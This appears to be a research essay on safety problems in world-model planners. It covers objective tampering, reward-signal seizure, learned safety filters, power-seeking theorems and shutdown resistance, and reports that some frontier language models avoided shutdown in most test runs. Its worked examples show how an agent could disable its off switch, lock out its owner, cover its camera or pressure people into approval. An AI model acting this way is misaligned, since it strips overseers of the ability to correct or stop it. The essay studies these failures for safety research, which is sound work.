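The robot locks the door if it takes account of how it will choose later. Otherwise it leaves the door open, because it wrongly assumes that it will still clear cups after she changes its objective. For the same reason, it wouldn't protect its objective against a burglar or a software fault. Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI agents will try to preserve their goals applies only to agents that take account of their later choices.

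Everitt and colleagues work out the difference in a small grid world. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial objective wrongly rewards rocks. If it passes a square where the user stands, the user corrects the objective. Two other squares switch the values of rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The best strategy depends on how the agent scores the future:

- An agent that scores by its future objective sets both values to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds.
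- An agent that scores by its present objective and takes account of its later choices avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that scores by its present objective and ignores its later choices doesn't avoid the user, so it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

Everitt and colleagues derived these strategies from the rules of the grid, so their analysis doesn't show how often a trained agent would find them. The results also hold only if the objective influences the world solely through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the robot's objective, the robot might change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

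LeCun's planner mostly doesn't account for its later choices. It plans the whole sequence under the present cost as if it would carry it all out, even though it will soon plan again, possibly with another objective. The critic could change this because it learns from the costs that actually followed past states, including costs that resulted from the robot's later choices. Suppose that on earlier evenings the owner came in, switched the robot to plates, and left it with a table full of cups. A critic trained on the cost of those cups would predict a high future cost when the door is open, so the planner could lower its predicted cost by locking the door.

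Everitt and colleagues mention a similar contrast between two standard learning algorithms. SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may naturally take account of later choices, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at each later step, may ignore them.

### What an immutable cost secures

LeCun's rule that training can't alter the intrinsic cost prevents an obvious failure. If training could lower the cost by changing the cost function, the easiest change would be to make it return zero for every state.

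Immutability adds less protection against deliberate tampering, since a planner that scores plans by its present cost already has no reason to rewrite that cost. It is still a useful second barrier in case the designers made a mistake elsewhere. But it also preserves a bad objective, which people may then find hard to correct. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once an agent is capable enough.

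The cost function can stay fixed while its inputs change. A hard-wired term that counts visible cups returns zero when the lens is covered. Further training can also change what the numbers in a latent state mean, which is how the vase term ended up penalising dim lamps. An agent that considers its later choices could foresee such a change. Everitt and colleagues show that this agent may have a reason to preserve its present world model, because the same cost function could lead it to pursue something else under a new one. A rule meant to keep the objective stable could therefore give the agent a reason to resist learning.

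The critic is open to tampering because it has to be trainable. Suppose there are five cups on the table, so the robot's cost is 5 per minute, and a towel slips over the camera for 30 minutes. The memory records a cost of 0 for that time instead of 150. A critic trained on this memory learns that a towel on the camera leads to a low future cost, so the planner may start reaching for towels. This can happen even though nobody altered the intrinsic cost and the robot didn't intend to corrupt its critic.

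In LeCun's scheme the critic also learns norms from people, so an agent could tamper with it by influencing them. A robot could, for example, pressure its owner into approving of whatever it does. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to remove this incentive. One is to have the agent pursue what its owner intends and treat her statements only as evidence of that. Forced approval is poor evidence of what she intends, so the agent gains nothing by forcing it. The other is to have the agent predict what she would have approved if it had followed a fixed, harmless routine, and pursue that.

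Both methods can lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction. The first requires the designer to specify how the owner's statements relate to her intentions, and if the specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss the correction as uninformative. With the second, the agent may ignore a correction that she wouldn't have made under the harmless routine. Neither method prevents the agent from interrogating her to learn her wishes faster.

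"Hard-wired" means the learning algorithm can't write to the intrinsic cost. A robot with hands or a network connection may still be able to reach the computer that stores it, or the cable from the camera. Isolating or encrypting the scoring process would help for a while, but Everitt and colleagues doubt such defences would stop increasingly capable agents. They prefer designs in which the agent gains nothing by tampering.

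### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an advanced agent that learns its goal from a signal would probably seize control of the signal. Cohen explained the reasoning in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward.

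Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward could be the number on the box, or it could be the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the paper, so the agent drops the hypothesis about the box and from then on maximises what the camera sees.

The full argument rests on six assumptions, which Cohen assesses one by one in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In outline they are:

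1. A sufficiently advanced agent comes up with hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It doesn't start out with a very strong bias towards the hypothesis about the box.
4. The test is cheap.
5. Securing lasting control of the signal is possible.
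6. A sufficiently advanced agent would win a contest with people over that control.

The first four assumptions lead to tampering and the last two to catastrophe. Even an agent that is 99.9999% sure of full reward for the next million years could raise that probability to 99.99999%, for example by building a defence against comets. Every improvement takes resources. The University of Oxford's summary of the work describes an agent that outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none to grow food.

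Cohen himself says the third assumption fails for a chess program, because the hypothesis "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and people watching it. He has also designed an agent that violates the second assumption, though he doesn't expect ordinary progress to produce one by accident.

One of his interviewers suggested showing the agent the sheet of paper during training and telling it that this doesn't count. Cohen replied that the message would need its own signal, such as a button, and the agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. He conceded that enough training like this might bias an agent against the hypothesis about the camera, and said he would like people to investigate whether it does.

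The other objection was that an agent able to take over the world could more easily edit its own code. Cohen answered that editing its code wouldn't change the number the camera sees, and that an agent that only hacked itself would expect people to shut it down the next day. The interviewer wasn't persuaded. The answer fits an agent that scores plans by its present objective, as long as that objective really is about the number the camera sees.

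The introduction to the interview mentions a more basic criticism of the argument, that a system trained by reward may not be pursuing reward at all. This criticism applies to a trained policy, which need not represent the reward, but much less to a planner, whose program explicitly searches for a low cost.

A different part of the argument doesn't apply to a planner with a hand-written cost. The planner doesn't have to infer its goal from a reward, so it has no reason to test hypotheses about the goal by putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. But its latent states are still ambiguous in a similar way. A number that tracks cups could represent cups on the table or in the camera image, and recordings made with an uncovered lens fit both interpretations equally well.

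Developers could add recordings in which someone covers the lens, moves some cups, and then uncovers the lens. If the robot has other evidence of what happened while the lens was covered, such as touch or sound, its world model will predict the next clear image better by keeping track of the cups themselves. The cost function would then have to use that part of the latent state, and the owner would need to check that it still does when the towel covers the lens.

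## Do guardrails on predicted states keep the agent safe?

Even if nobody covers the camera and the robot's cost function uses a part of the latent state that tracks the vase, the owner still has to decide how to weigh danger to the vase against time.

### Penalties and hard limits

LeCun's guardrails are penalties, so the agent can still choose a dangerous plan if it saves enough time. A hard limit removes dangerous plans from the search, however quick they are.

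Suppose the world model predicts that route A has a 0.1 chance of breaking the vase and that route B has none. If the penalty is 30 times the chance of breakage, route A's total is 10 + 30 × 0.1 = 13, so the agent still chooses it over route B, whose total is 14. With a weight of 50, route A's total rises to 15 and the agent chooses route B. A hard limit of 0.05 on the chance of breakage also rules out route A. But if the model wrongly predicts a chance of 0.02 for route A, the agent chooses route A in all three cases.

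| Predicted chance that route A breaks the vase | Penalty weight 30 | Penalty weight 50 | Hard limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A costs 13; planner picks A | A costs 15; planner picks B | A excluded; planner picks B |
| 0.02 | A costs 10.6; planner picks A | A costs 11; planner picks A | A allowed; planner picks A |

With a weight of 50, a broken vase counts as much as a 50-second delay, so the planner will accept a risk of up to 0.08 to save 4 seconds. If someone blocks route B and the detour takes 34 seconds, route A saves 24 seconds, and the planner will accept a risk of up to 0.48. The hard limit stays at 0.05 in both situations.

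A hard limit has its own drawbacks. Sometimes no plan satisfies it, so someone has to decide in advance what the robot should do in that case. The planner also ignores any risk below the limit, so it chooses a 10-second route with a risk of 0.049 over an 11-second route with no risk. The owner can avoid this second problem by penalizing risk as well.

Neither approach prevents model exploitation. Suppose the planner considers 300 variants of route A, each with a true risk of 0.1, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. Each variant has a 0.6% chance that its predicted risk falls below the limit of 0.05, so the chance that at least one of the 300 does is about 85%.

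### Why checking the next state is not enough

Even with perfect predictions, a limit that applies only to the next state can come too late. Suppose the robot is 2 decimetres from the vase and rolling straight towards it at 3 decimetres per step, and it can change its speed by at most 1 per step. If it brakes as hard as it can, it moves 2 decimetres in the next step and reaches the vase without pushing it, so that state passes the check. But in the following step it can only slow to a speed of 1, so it moves another decimetre and knocks the vase over.

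The check has to identify states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. Let l(z) be the safety margin of a state z, which is negative once a failure has happened. Here it is the distance left before the robot starts pushing the vase. Unlike a cost, a higher margin is better. Now suppose that the robot does nothing from this moment on except try to stay safe. Let V be the smallest margin along the safest course it can take:

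V(z_0) = max over action sequences of min(l(z_0), l(z_1), l(z_2), …)

The present margin, l(z_0), is the same whatever the robot does next. It can therefore come out of the maximisation, which leaves the same problem starting one step later:

V(z) = min(l(z), max over actions of V(next z))

At a distance of 2 and a speed of 3, the hardest braking gives margins of 2, 0 and −1, so V is −1 and the robot can't avoid the vase. At a distance of 5 and the same speed, the margins are 5, 3, 2 and 2, so V is 2.

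Control engineers call this Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. Once they have V, a safety filter needs to predict only one step ahead. If V is above a small threshold after the proposed action, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V.

A planner with a long enough horizon could predict the collision without V. But V-JEPA 2-AC plans only one step ahead, and V would account for failures beyond that step, much as LeCun's critic accounts for later costs. V depends on what counts as failure but not on the task, so the same V can be used for many tasks.

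### Learning V from images

Engineers can compute V almost exactly for a car described by its position and direction. For a latent state with hundreds of numbers, they have to train a network to estimate it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) did this in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recordings that include failures.
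2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier on the labels to estimate l(z).
3. Use reinforcement learning inside the world model to learn V and a safety policy, which chooses the action with the highest V.
4. While the robot works, predict the result of each proposed action, and hand over to the safety policy if V is too low.

In a simple driving simulation, the result could be compared with an exact calculation. Using camera images and the car's heading, the safety policy prevented a collision from 240 of the 250 starting positions where one was avoidable. A version with access to the car's true state did so from 246.

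In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the learned V turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier for visible failures gave a warning only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen.

The same experiment offers some evidence about penalties. The arm's policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, and Nakamura and colleagues tried various weights to get good performance, but it still toppled a block in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter, this fell to 20%, while successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. The penalty was part of the policy's training rather than a planner's cost function, so a planner with the same penalty might have done better or worse.

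They then used a real arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles. The world model, a version of DINO-WM, learned from 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled the sweets. A policy that had learned a bad grip spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4, and only one sweet in 3 of those. The filter didn't interfere with a well-trained policy.

Nakamura and colleagues also let a person steer the arm, and the filter blocked sharp upward pulls that would have emptied the bag. The filter works the same way whoever or whatever proposes the action. It could therefore check actions from the fast mode in LeCun's design, to which guardrails on plans don't apply. The world model would have to run for every action, but only one step ahead.

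The filter still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. It failed with bags of plain and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers attribute this to the world model, which had not learned how the new bags would move, although the encoder recognised the bags as similar.

### Choosing the limit with a picture

That filter uses one fixed definition of failure, so its developers have to train a new V to guard against a different one. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by letting the user supply an image of what must not happen. During training, any image from the recordings can serve as the forbidden one, so the network learns V as a function of both the state and the forbidden image.

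As with a goal picture, comparing encodings directly doesn't show which differences matter. The researchers therefore trained another network to measure similarity by the features relevant to the failure, such as the positions of objects. In a driving simulation, the filter classified 48% of unsafe states as safe without this network and 8% with it. The car stayed safe from 92% of the starting positions where that was possible, compared with 91% for a filter trained on a single fixed obstacle.

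The user can also choose how cautious the filter is without changing V. When the examples used to set the threshold counted anything within 0.3 metres as a failure, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38 metres. When the cutoff was 0.5 metres, it averaged 0.57 metres.

A person used the arm to sweep chocolates around a real table while the filter kept the chocolates out of the region shown in the picture. The owner of the cup-carrying robot might similarly show it a photograph of a broken vase. But the method handles only images like those in the world model's training data, so her photograph won't help much if that data contains no broken vases. The method also needs detailed labels to learn which similarities matter.

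### When the filter's own predictions are wrong

A filter that relies on a world model inherits the model's errors. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a car that had to avoid two regions. The recordings used to train the world model never showed the car entering one of them. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the prediction. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the drive.

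Their solution is to treat unfamiliarity as another kind of failure. The disagreement within an ensemble of networks gives an uncertainty u. The new safety margin is

l_new = min(l(z), κ × (ε − u))

where ε is the highest uncertainty they accept and κ is a positive scaling constant. The margin turns negative if the state looks like a known failure or if u exceeds ε. V then also warns against states from which the robot can't avoid ending up somewhere unfamiliar.

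The test used a world model trained on 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region. The resulting filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When ε was raised by 0.3, it detected 43% of unsafe states. A version that checked only whether the predicted state looked familiar detected 56% of unsafe states.

In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, the arm failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the older filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the older one, and the arm ran out of time in 8% of runs instead of 1%.

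Seo and colleagues choose ε using recordings held out of training, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This gives a statistical guarantee on the rate of false alarms for familiar movements, but not on how often the filter misses dangerous movements.

The networks can also all be wrong in the same way. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still agreed, the uncertainty stayed below its threshold, and the car hit an obstacle.

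Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows one step later. Let e be the distance between the predicted latent state and the one the encoder then produces. If recent values of e are large, the filter considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the worst V among them:

V_cautious = min V(z) over all z within a distance q of the predicted state

The radius q rises and falls with recent errors, up to a fixed maximum. When the car entered the slippery area, the error e jumped, q grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

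Cao and Bansal also simulated an arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. In one run, the filter of Nakamura and colleagues intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the cautious filter intervened early enough. When Cao and Bansal deliberately worsened the world model's predictions, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures but often stopped the arm from finishing. The cautious filter had the highest success rate.

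One study compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tossed a tomato into a bin. When the camera images were delayed, the study's own filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other three.

The cautious filter starts with its widest radius when it has little data, but it can only respond to errors it has observed. This works well if the floor becomes slippery a metre before the vase. If the world model has been accurate all evening and its first serious error is about the movement that breaks the vase, the filter observes the error only after the vase is broken.

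### Filters that stop the robot from working

A filter can prevent every accident by stopping the robot from doing anything. Something close to this happened in a later experiment on the Skittles task (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025, *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*). Without a filter, the arm spilled sweets in 62% of runs and succeeded in 38%. With a filter that switches to the safety policy at the last moment, it never spilled, but it stalled in 62% of runs and still succeeded in 38%.

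Their alternative is a control barrier function, which limits how quickly the safety margin may shrink. In its basic form, it accepts an action only if

V(next z) ≥ α × V(z)

with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.9 and the margin is 100 centimetres, the next step must leave at least 90, and the step after that at least 81. The robot therefore slows down gradually as it approaches the vase. When a proposed action breaks the rule, the filter looks for the most similar action that satisfies it. An arm that is about to lift the bag dangerously can slide it along the table instead.

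For this to work, V has to show which of two actions is safer well before anything goes wrong. A yes-or-no classifier tends to give every action the same high score until just before a failure. The researchers therefore trained l(z) to change gradually between safe and failed states. They also trained V on actions that both the task policy and the safety policy would propose. The resulting filter again prevented every spill, and the arm succeeded in 80% of runs and stalled in 20%. Without the gradual l(z), the arm stalled as often as with the switching filter.

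The tests covered 60 runs per filter with one arm and one kind of bag, so a spill rate of zero doesn't show that spills are impossible. But useful work improved substantially, even though the definition of a spill was no looser.

### Setting the threshold

Developers need to decide how dangerous an action must look before a filter refuses it. Conformal calibration is a way to set this threshold from recorded hazards. They give each hazard a danger score, sort the n scores, and put the threshold at the k-th lowest. If a new hazard comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the old ones. The filter therefore misses it with probability at most

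k / (n + 1)

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used this method in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. With 598 hazards, they set the threshold at the 11th lowest score, which limits the miss rate to 1.8%.

Calibration guarantees a limit on the number of hazards the filter accepts, even if the danger score is poor. But it doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses, and a poor score gives many safe actions high values too, so the filter has to refuse them to catch nearly all the hazards.

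### States that the encoder merges

Some of these refusals are unavoidable because of the encoder. Suppose it gives the same latent state to two scenes, one with the vase in the robot's path and one without. A filter that uses only the latent state and the proposed action makes the same decision in both scenes, so it either accepts the action when the vase is in the way or refuses it when the path is clear. More training of the filter can't help, because the latent state doesn't contain the difference between the scenes.

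This applies to any function of the latent state and the action, including a guardrail term in LeCun's objective. The guardrail term has the same value in both scenes, whatever weight the owner gives it.

In real recordings, two latent states are almost never exactly equal. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. Suppose there are three cells:

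| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |

To accept no hazard, the filter has to refuse everything in cells 2 and 3, including 60 of the 100 safe actions. Refusing only those two cells is enough, so the minimum share of safe actions it must refuse is 60%. Mootz and colleagues call this minimum the overlap. The same proof works for any number of cells. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the overlap is not a strict minimum for classifiers. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells.

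The experiment compared three designs on a task in which a ball had to roll through a U-shaped maze with one randomly placed block. The block was visible in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The first design used a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second added the safety labels to the world model's training. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the safety labels. All three used the same planner, which ran the cross-entropy method on a JEPA world model.

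| | Ordinary latent state | Safety labels in world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Pairs of scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Goals reached by the planner | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The scenes in each pair differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one and hazardous in the other. The ordinary encoder's input images showed the block, but the encoder left it out of the latent state because its training rule didn't require keeping it. Adding the safety labels to the world model's training changed surprisingly little.

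All three filters came close to the target of missing 2% of hazards, but the one using the ordinary latent state missed 15% of those caused by the block. Many hazards came from the walls, and the filter could predict these from the ball's position. A filter can therefore have a low overall miss rate and still miss many hazards of one kind.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals that weren't cut off by the block, but 37% of all runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The filter with the separate encoder cut those shares to 6% and 1% without reducing the share of goals reached. The other two filters prevented slightly more wall contacts, mostly by stopping the ball. In the maze, at least, the filter with the separate encoder was clearly the best choice.

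A filter with a separate encoder can check the next action but not the later states in a plan, because the encoder needs a real camera image and the planner has none for states it has only predicted. To score those states, developers would also have to train a model to predict the encoder's latent states.

Mootz and colleagues used one maze and one world model, and they calibrated the filters on random actions. A planner doesn't choose its actions at random, so the guarantee doesn't cover the actions it proposes. They leave this problem to future work, and model exploitation makes it serious.

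### Predictions as a guard for language-model agents

Language-model agents can use predictions too. Before an agent sends an email or switches on an oven, a language model describes what would probably happen and which rules the action might break. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents without predictions, agents that could use predictions as advice, and agents with a gate that sent risky actions back for revision. The gate resembles a hard limit, whereas the agent decides how much weight to give the advice.

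They tested four language models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. Each cell in the table gives the results without predictions, with advice and with the gate, in that order. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last is the percentage of household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Model | Keeping to safety rules, digital | Completing the task, digital | Safe success, household |
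|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

In the digital tasks, all four models followed the rules better with the gate, though GLM and GPT completed less of their work. In the household tasks, only Gemini completed more tasks safely with the gate. Advice made little consistent difference in either setting. The gate used about six times as many tokens as running without prediction in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks.

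Guardrails on predicted states can fail partly because the predictions aren't reliable enough, especially over longer horizons. A model can be right most of the time because most actions are harmless, yet still miss many of the dangerous ones.

The agents also made poor use of the predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that some of the safety gains remained even after they corrupted the predictions, possibly because any interruption makes an agent reconsider, whether or not the warning is correct. When the researchers verified predictions for single actions in a sandbox, the agents still broke safety rules later.

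A planner always takes a guardrail into account when it is part of the cost function, but it uses the world model's predictions just as consistently when they are wrong.

### Has anyone tested LeCun's guardrails?

No published experiment seems to have tested a JEPA planner that minimises a task cost plus guardrail costs, as LeCun's design requires. The diagrams in his slides of April 2026 show guardrail costs next to the task cost, but the planners whose results he reports there minimise the distance to a goal. So do the planners in the published tests of DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel.

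The maze experiment comes closest, since it combines a JEPA planner with a learned safety check. But the check is outside the objective. The planner proposes an action without considering the block, and the filter either lets the action through or brakes. With a guardrail in the objective, the planner could have looked for a way around the danger from the start. In the Skittles experiments, DINO-WM predicted the results of actions chosen by a person or a trained policy, not by a planner.

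Early work on safety limits inside latent planners includes a method by Nath and colleagues (2026), cited by Mootz and colleagues, that combines a safety classifier on a frozen world model with model predictive control. The most useful test of LeCun's claim would be to run one JEPA planner on the same tasks without guardrails, with penalties, and with hard limits. It would count accidents as well as completed tasks and include objects and movements missing from the recordings. Until somebody does this, the evidence for his guardrails is indirect. Learned filters have reduced accidents considerably on a few short tasks, but most still let some through.

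### Harms without examples

Most of these filters learned what failure looks like from examples, which a laboratory can collect by, for instance, spilling 150 bags of sweets and labelling the pictures. Nakamura and colleagues say that their filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

The number of examples also limits how strict a calibrated threshold can be. Since k is at least 1, a miss rate of δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards. That is 49 hazards for a miss rate of 2%, and 999,999 for one in a million. It is easy to record 49 spills of sweets, but nobody should try to record 49 fires in occupied houses except in simulation, and a simulation includes only the causes of fire that its designers thought of.

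Treating everything unfamiliar as dangerous would catch some harms that nobody has recorded. But it would also stop the robot when the owner buys a new kind of chair, and it would miss a harm made up entirely of familiar steps.

Suppose the robot gradually takes over the errands that used to bring the owner's friends to her house. Each delivery looks like hundreds of others in the recordings, and no image shows a failure that anyone could label. The robot may follow every guardrail for a year before anyone notices that she has lost touch with her friends.

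## Can people still stop the agent or change its objective?

The robot's owner finally notices that she no longer spends time with her friends because the robot runs her errands. She wants to switch it off for a few weeks or change its objective. A planner that can predict either step may find a plan that prevents it.

### How planning can lead to resistance

Suppose that finishing its task is worth 10 to the robot, and that being off before the task is done is worth 0. (Higher values are better in this section.) The world model predicts a 0.3 probability that somebody will press the off switch. The robot can disable the switch first, at a cost of 1:

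Leave the switch alone: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Disable the switch: 10 − 1 = 9

The planner chooses to disable the switch. The objective has no term for survival or for power over people. It values only the finished task, and the robot can't finish the task while it is off. If the task is worth V, the probability of a press is p, and disabling the switch costs c, the planner disables the switch when

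p × V > c

Here a probability above 0.1 is enough. If the task were worth 100, a probability above 0.01 would be enough.

Staying on is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that survival and resources would help with a very wide range of goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if it has been switched off.

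The robot resists only if its world model predicts that someone may press the switch, if it has some way to disable the switch, and if the press falls within its planning horizon or is covered by its critic's estimate. With a world model trained on recordings in which nobody touches the switch, leaving the switch alone would score 10 and disabling it would score 9, so the robot would leave it alone. This probably applies to DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel.

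The same reasoning explains why the robot might lock the kitchen door to keep its owner from changing its objective.

### Do most objectives favour staying on?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to show that resistance to shutdown doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of objective. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two spots. The three endings have the values 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest value in two of the six possible orders, and the agent does best by staying on in the other four. If the room had 99 spots, shutdown would be best in only 1% of the orders. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" objectives favour staying on, they mean most ways of assigning a fixed set of values to the states.

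They define the power of a state as the value an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible objectives:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the value of being in state s now, and V*(s) is the highest total value the agent can get from s onwards. The discount factor γ is how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. If each state's R(s) is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

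The result about shutdown holds for an optimal agent that fully observes a finite world and maximises its long-run average reward. Shutdown must also be a state the agent cannot leave, and the agent must be able to reach other states where it can remain. The video game Pac-Man meets these conditions, so most possible objectives favour keeping Pac-Man alive, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

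Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks are only partly observable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Power in their sense can also be harmless. For example, their theory suggests that an agent in a room with a vase would tend not to break the vase straight away, because doing so would leave the agent with fewer options.

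In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad gives three reasons to doubt that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe. The first is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. Dmitri Gallow has argued that an agent that wants to keep its options open might even lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

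In his second objection, he replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland. An agent that enters can move around and count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most objectives favour entering it. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep forever and being shut down, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

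Finally, Thorstad questions whether an agent could easily have had the reassigned values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not avoid the opposite values just by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of orderings that favor crime but hardly changes what this person is likely to do.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the theory to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any objective that produces the right behaviour in training. Suppose the agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or move among nine states, none of which appeared in training and all of which it can revisit as often as it likes. If an objective makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the value of shutdown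 with that of any one of the nine states gives another objective that fits the training equally well but makes shutdown a worse choice, provided the agent cares enough about the future. At most one in ten of the objectives it could have learned therefore favours shutdown.

A second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), rejects the assumption that these objectives are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. This seems right for systems that learn general concepts, but LeCun's critic might generalise badly if its experience included very few shutdowns.

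For a planner with a hand-written cost function, the counting arguments matter less than the off-switch calculation, because the owner doesn't pick the objective at random and can check how it scores a robot that is off. If the objective is the distance to a goal picture, a robot switched off halfway across the room scores badly.

Thorstad's best reply to the switch calculation is that an agent may have several goals. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. If the robot's objective subtracted 5 for defying its owner, disabling the switch would be worth only 4, and the planner would leave the switch alone. LeCun's "submission to humans" guardrail would have to deter the planner in the same way, which works only if the program recognises every way of defying the owner.

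### Does intelligence bring a drive to dominate?

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 article in Scientific American, that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, humans get that drive from their evolution, not from their intelligence, and machines that did not have to compete for survival would have no reason to develop it.

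Byrnes replies that the hunger, pain and curiosity in LeCun's own design could lead to conflict with people. He works through what each would mean for a capable planner:

- *Hunger* could be a cost for a low battery. If the agent predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them into doing so or to secure a power supply that doesn't depend on them.
- *Pain* gives the agent a reason to gain control over anyone who might damage it or fail to protect it.
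- *Curiosity* gives it a reason to escape supervision if people don't offer it enough that is new.

Byrnes argues that removing these three terms would not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it reasons to stay on and acquire resources. He also does not think treating the agent well would be enough, because people with hunger, pain and curiosity but no concern for others may cooperate only while it suits them.

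The robot that disabled its switch did not want power for its own sake. LeCun and Zador are probably right that nobody should expect a planner to want that, but their argument doesn't show that a planner would leave its switch alone. It matters more whether designers will include terms that outweigh the benefits of resistance. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun argued that competent designers would put safeguards into the objective and keep a way to add new terms when a machine misbehaved.

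Tests on language models give some evidence of resistance to shutdown, although these models don't choose actions by minimising an explicit cost. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

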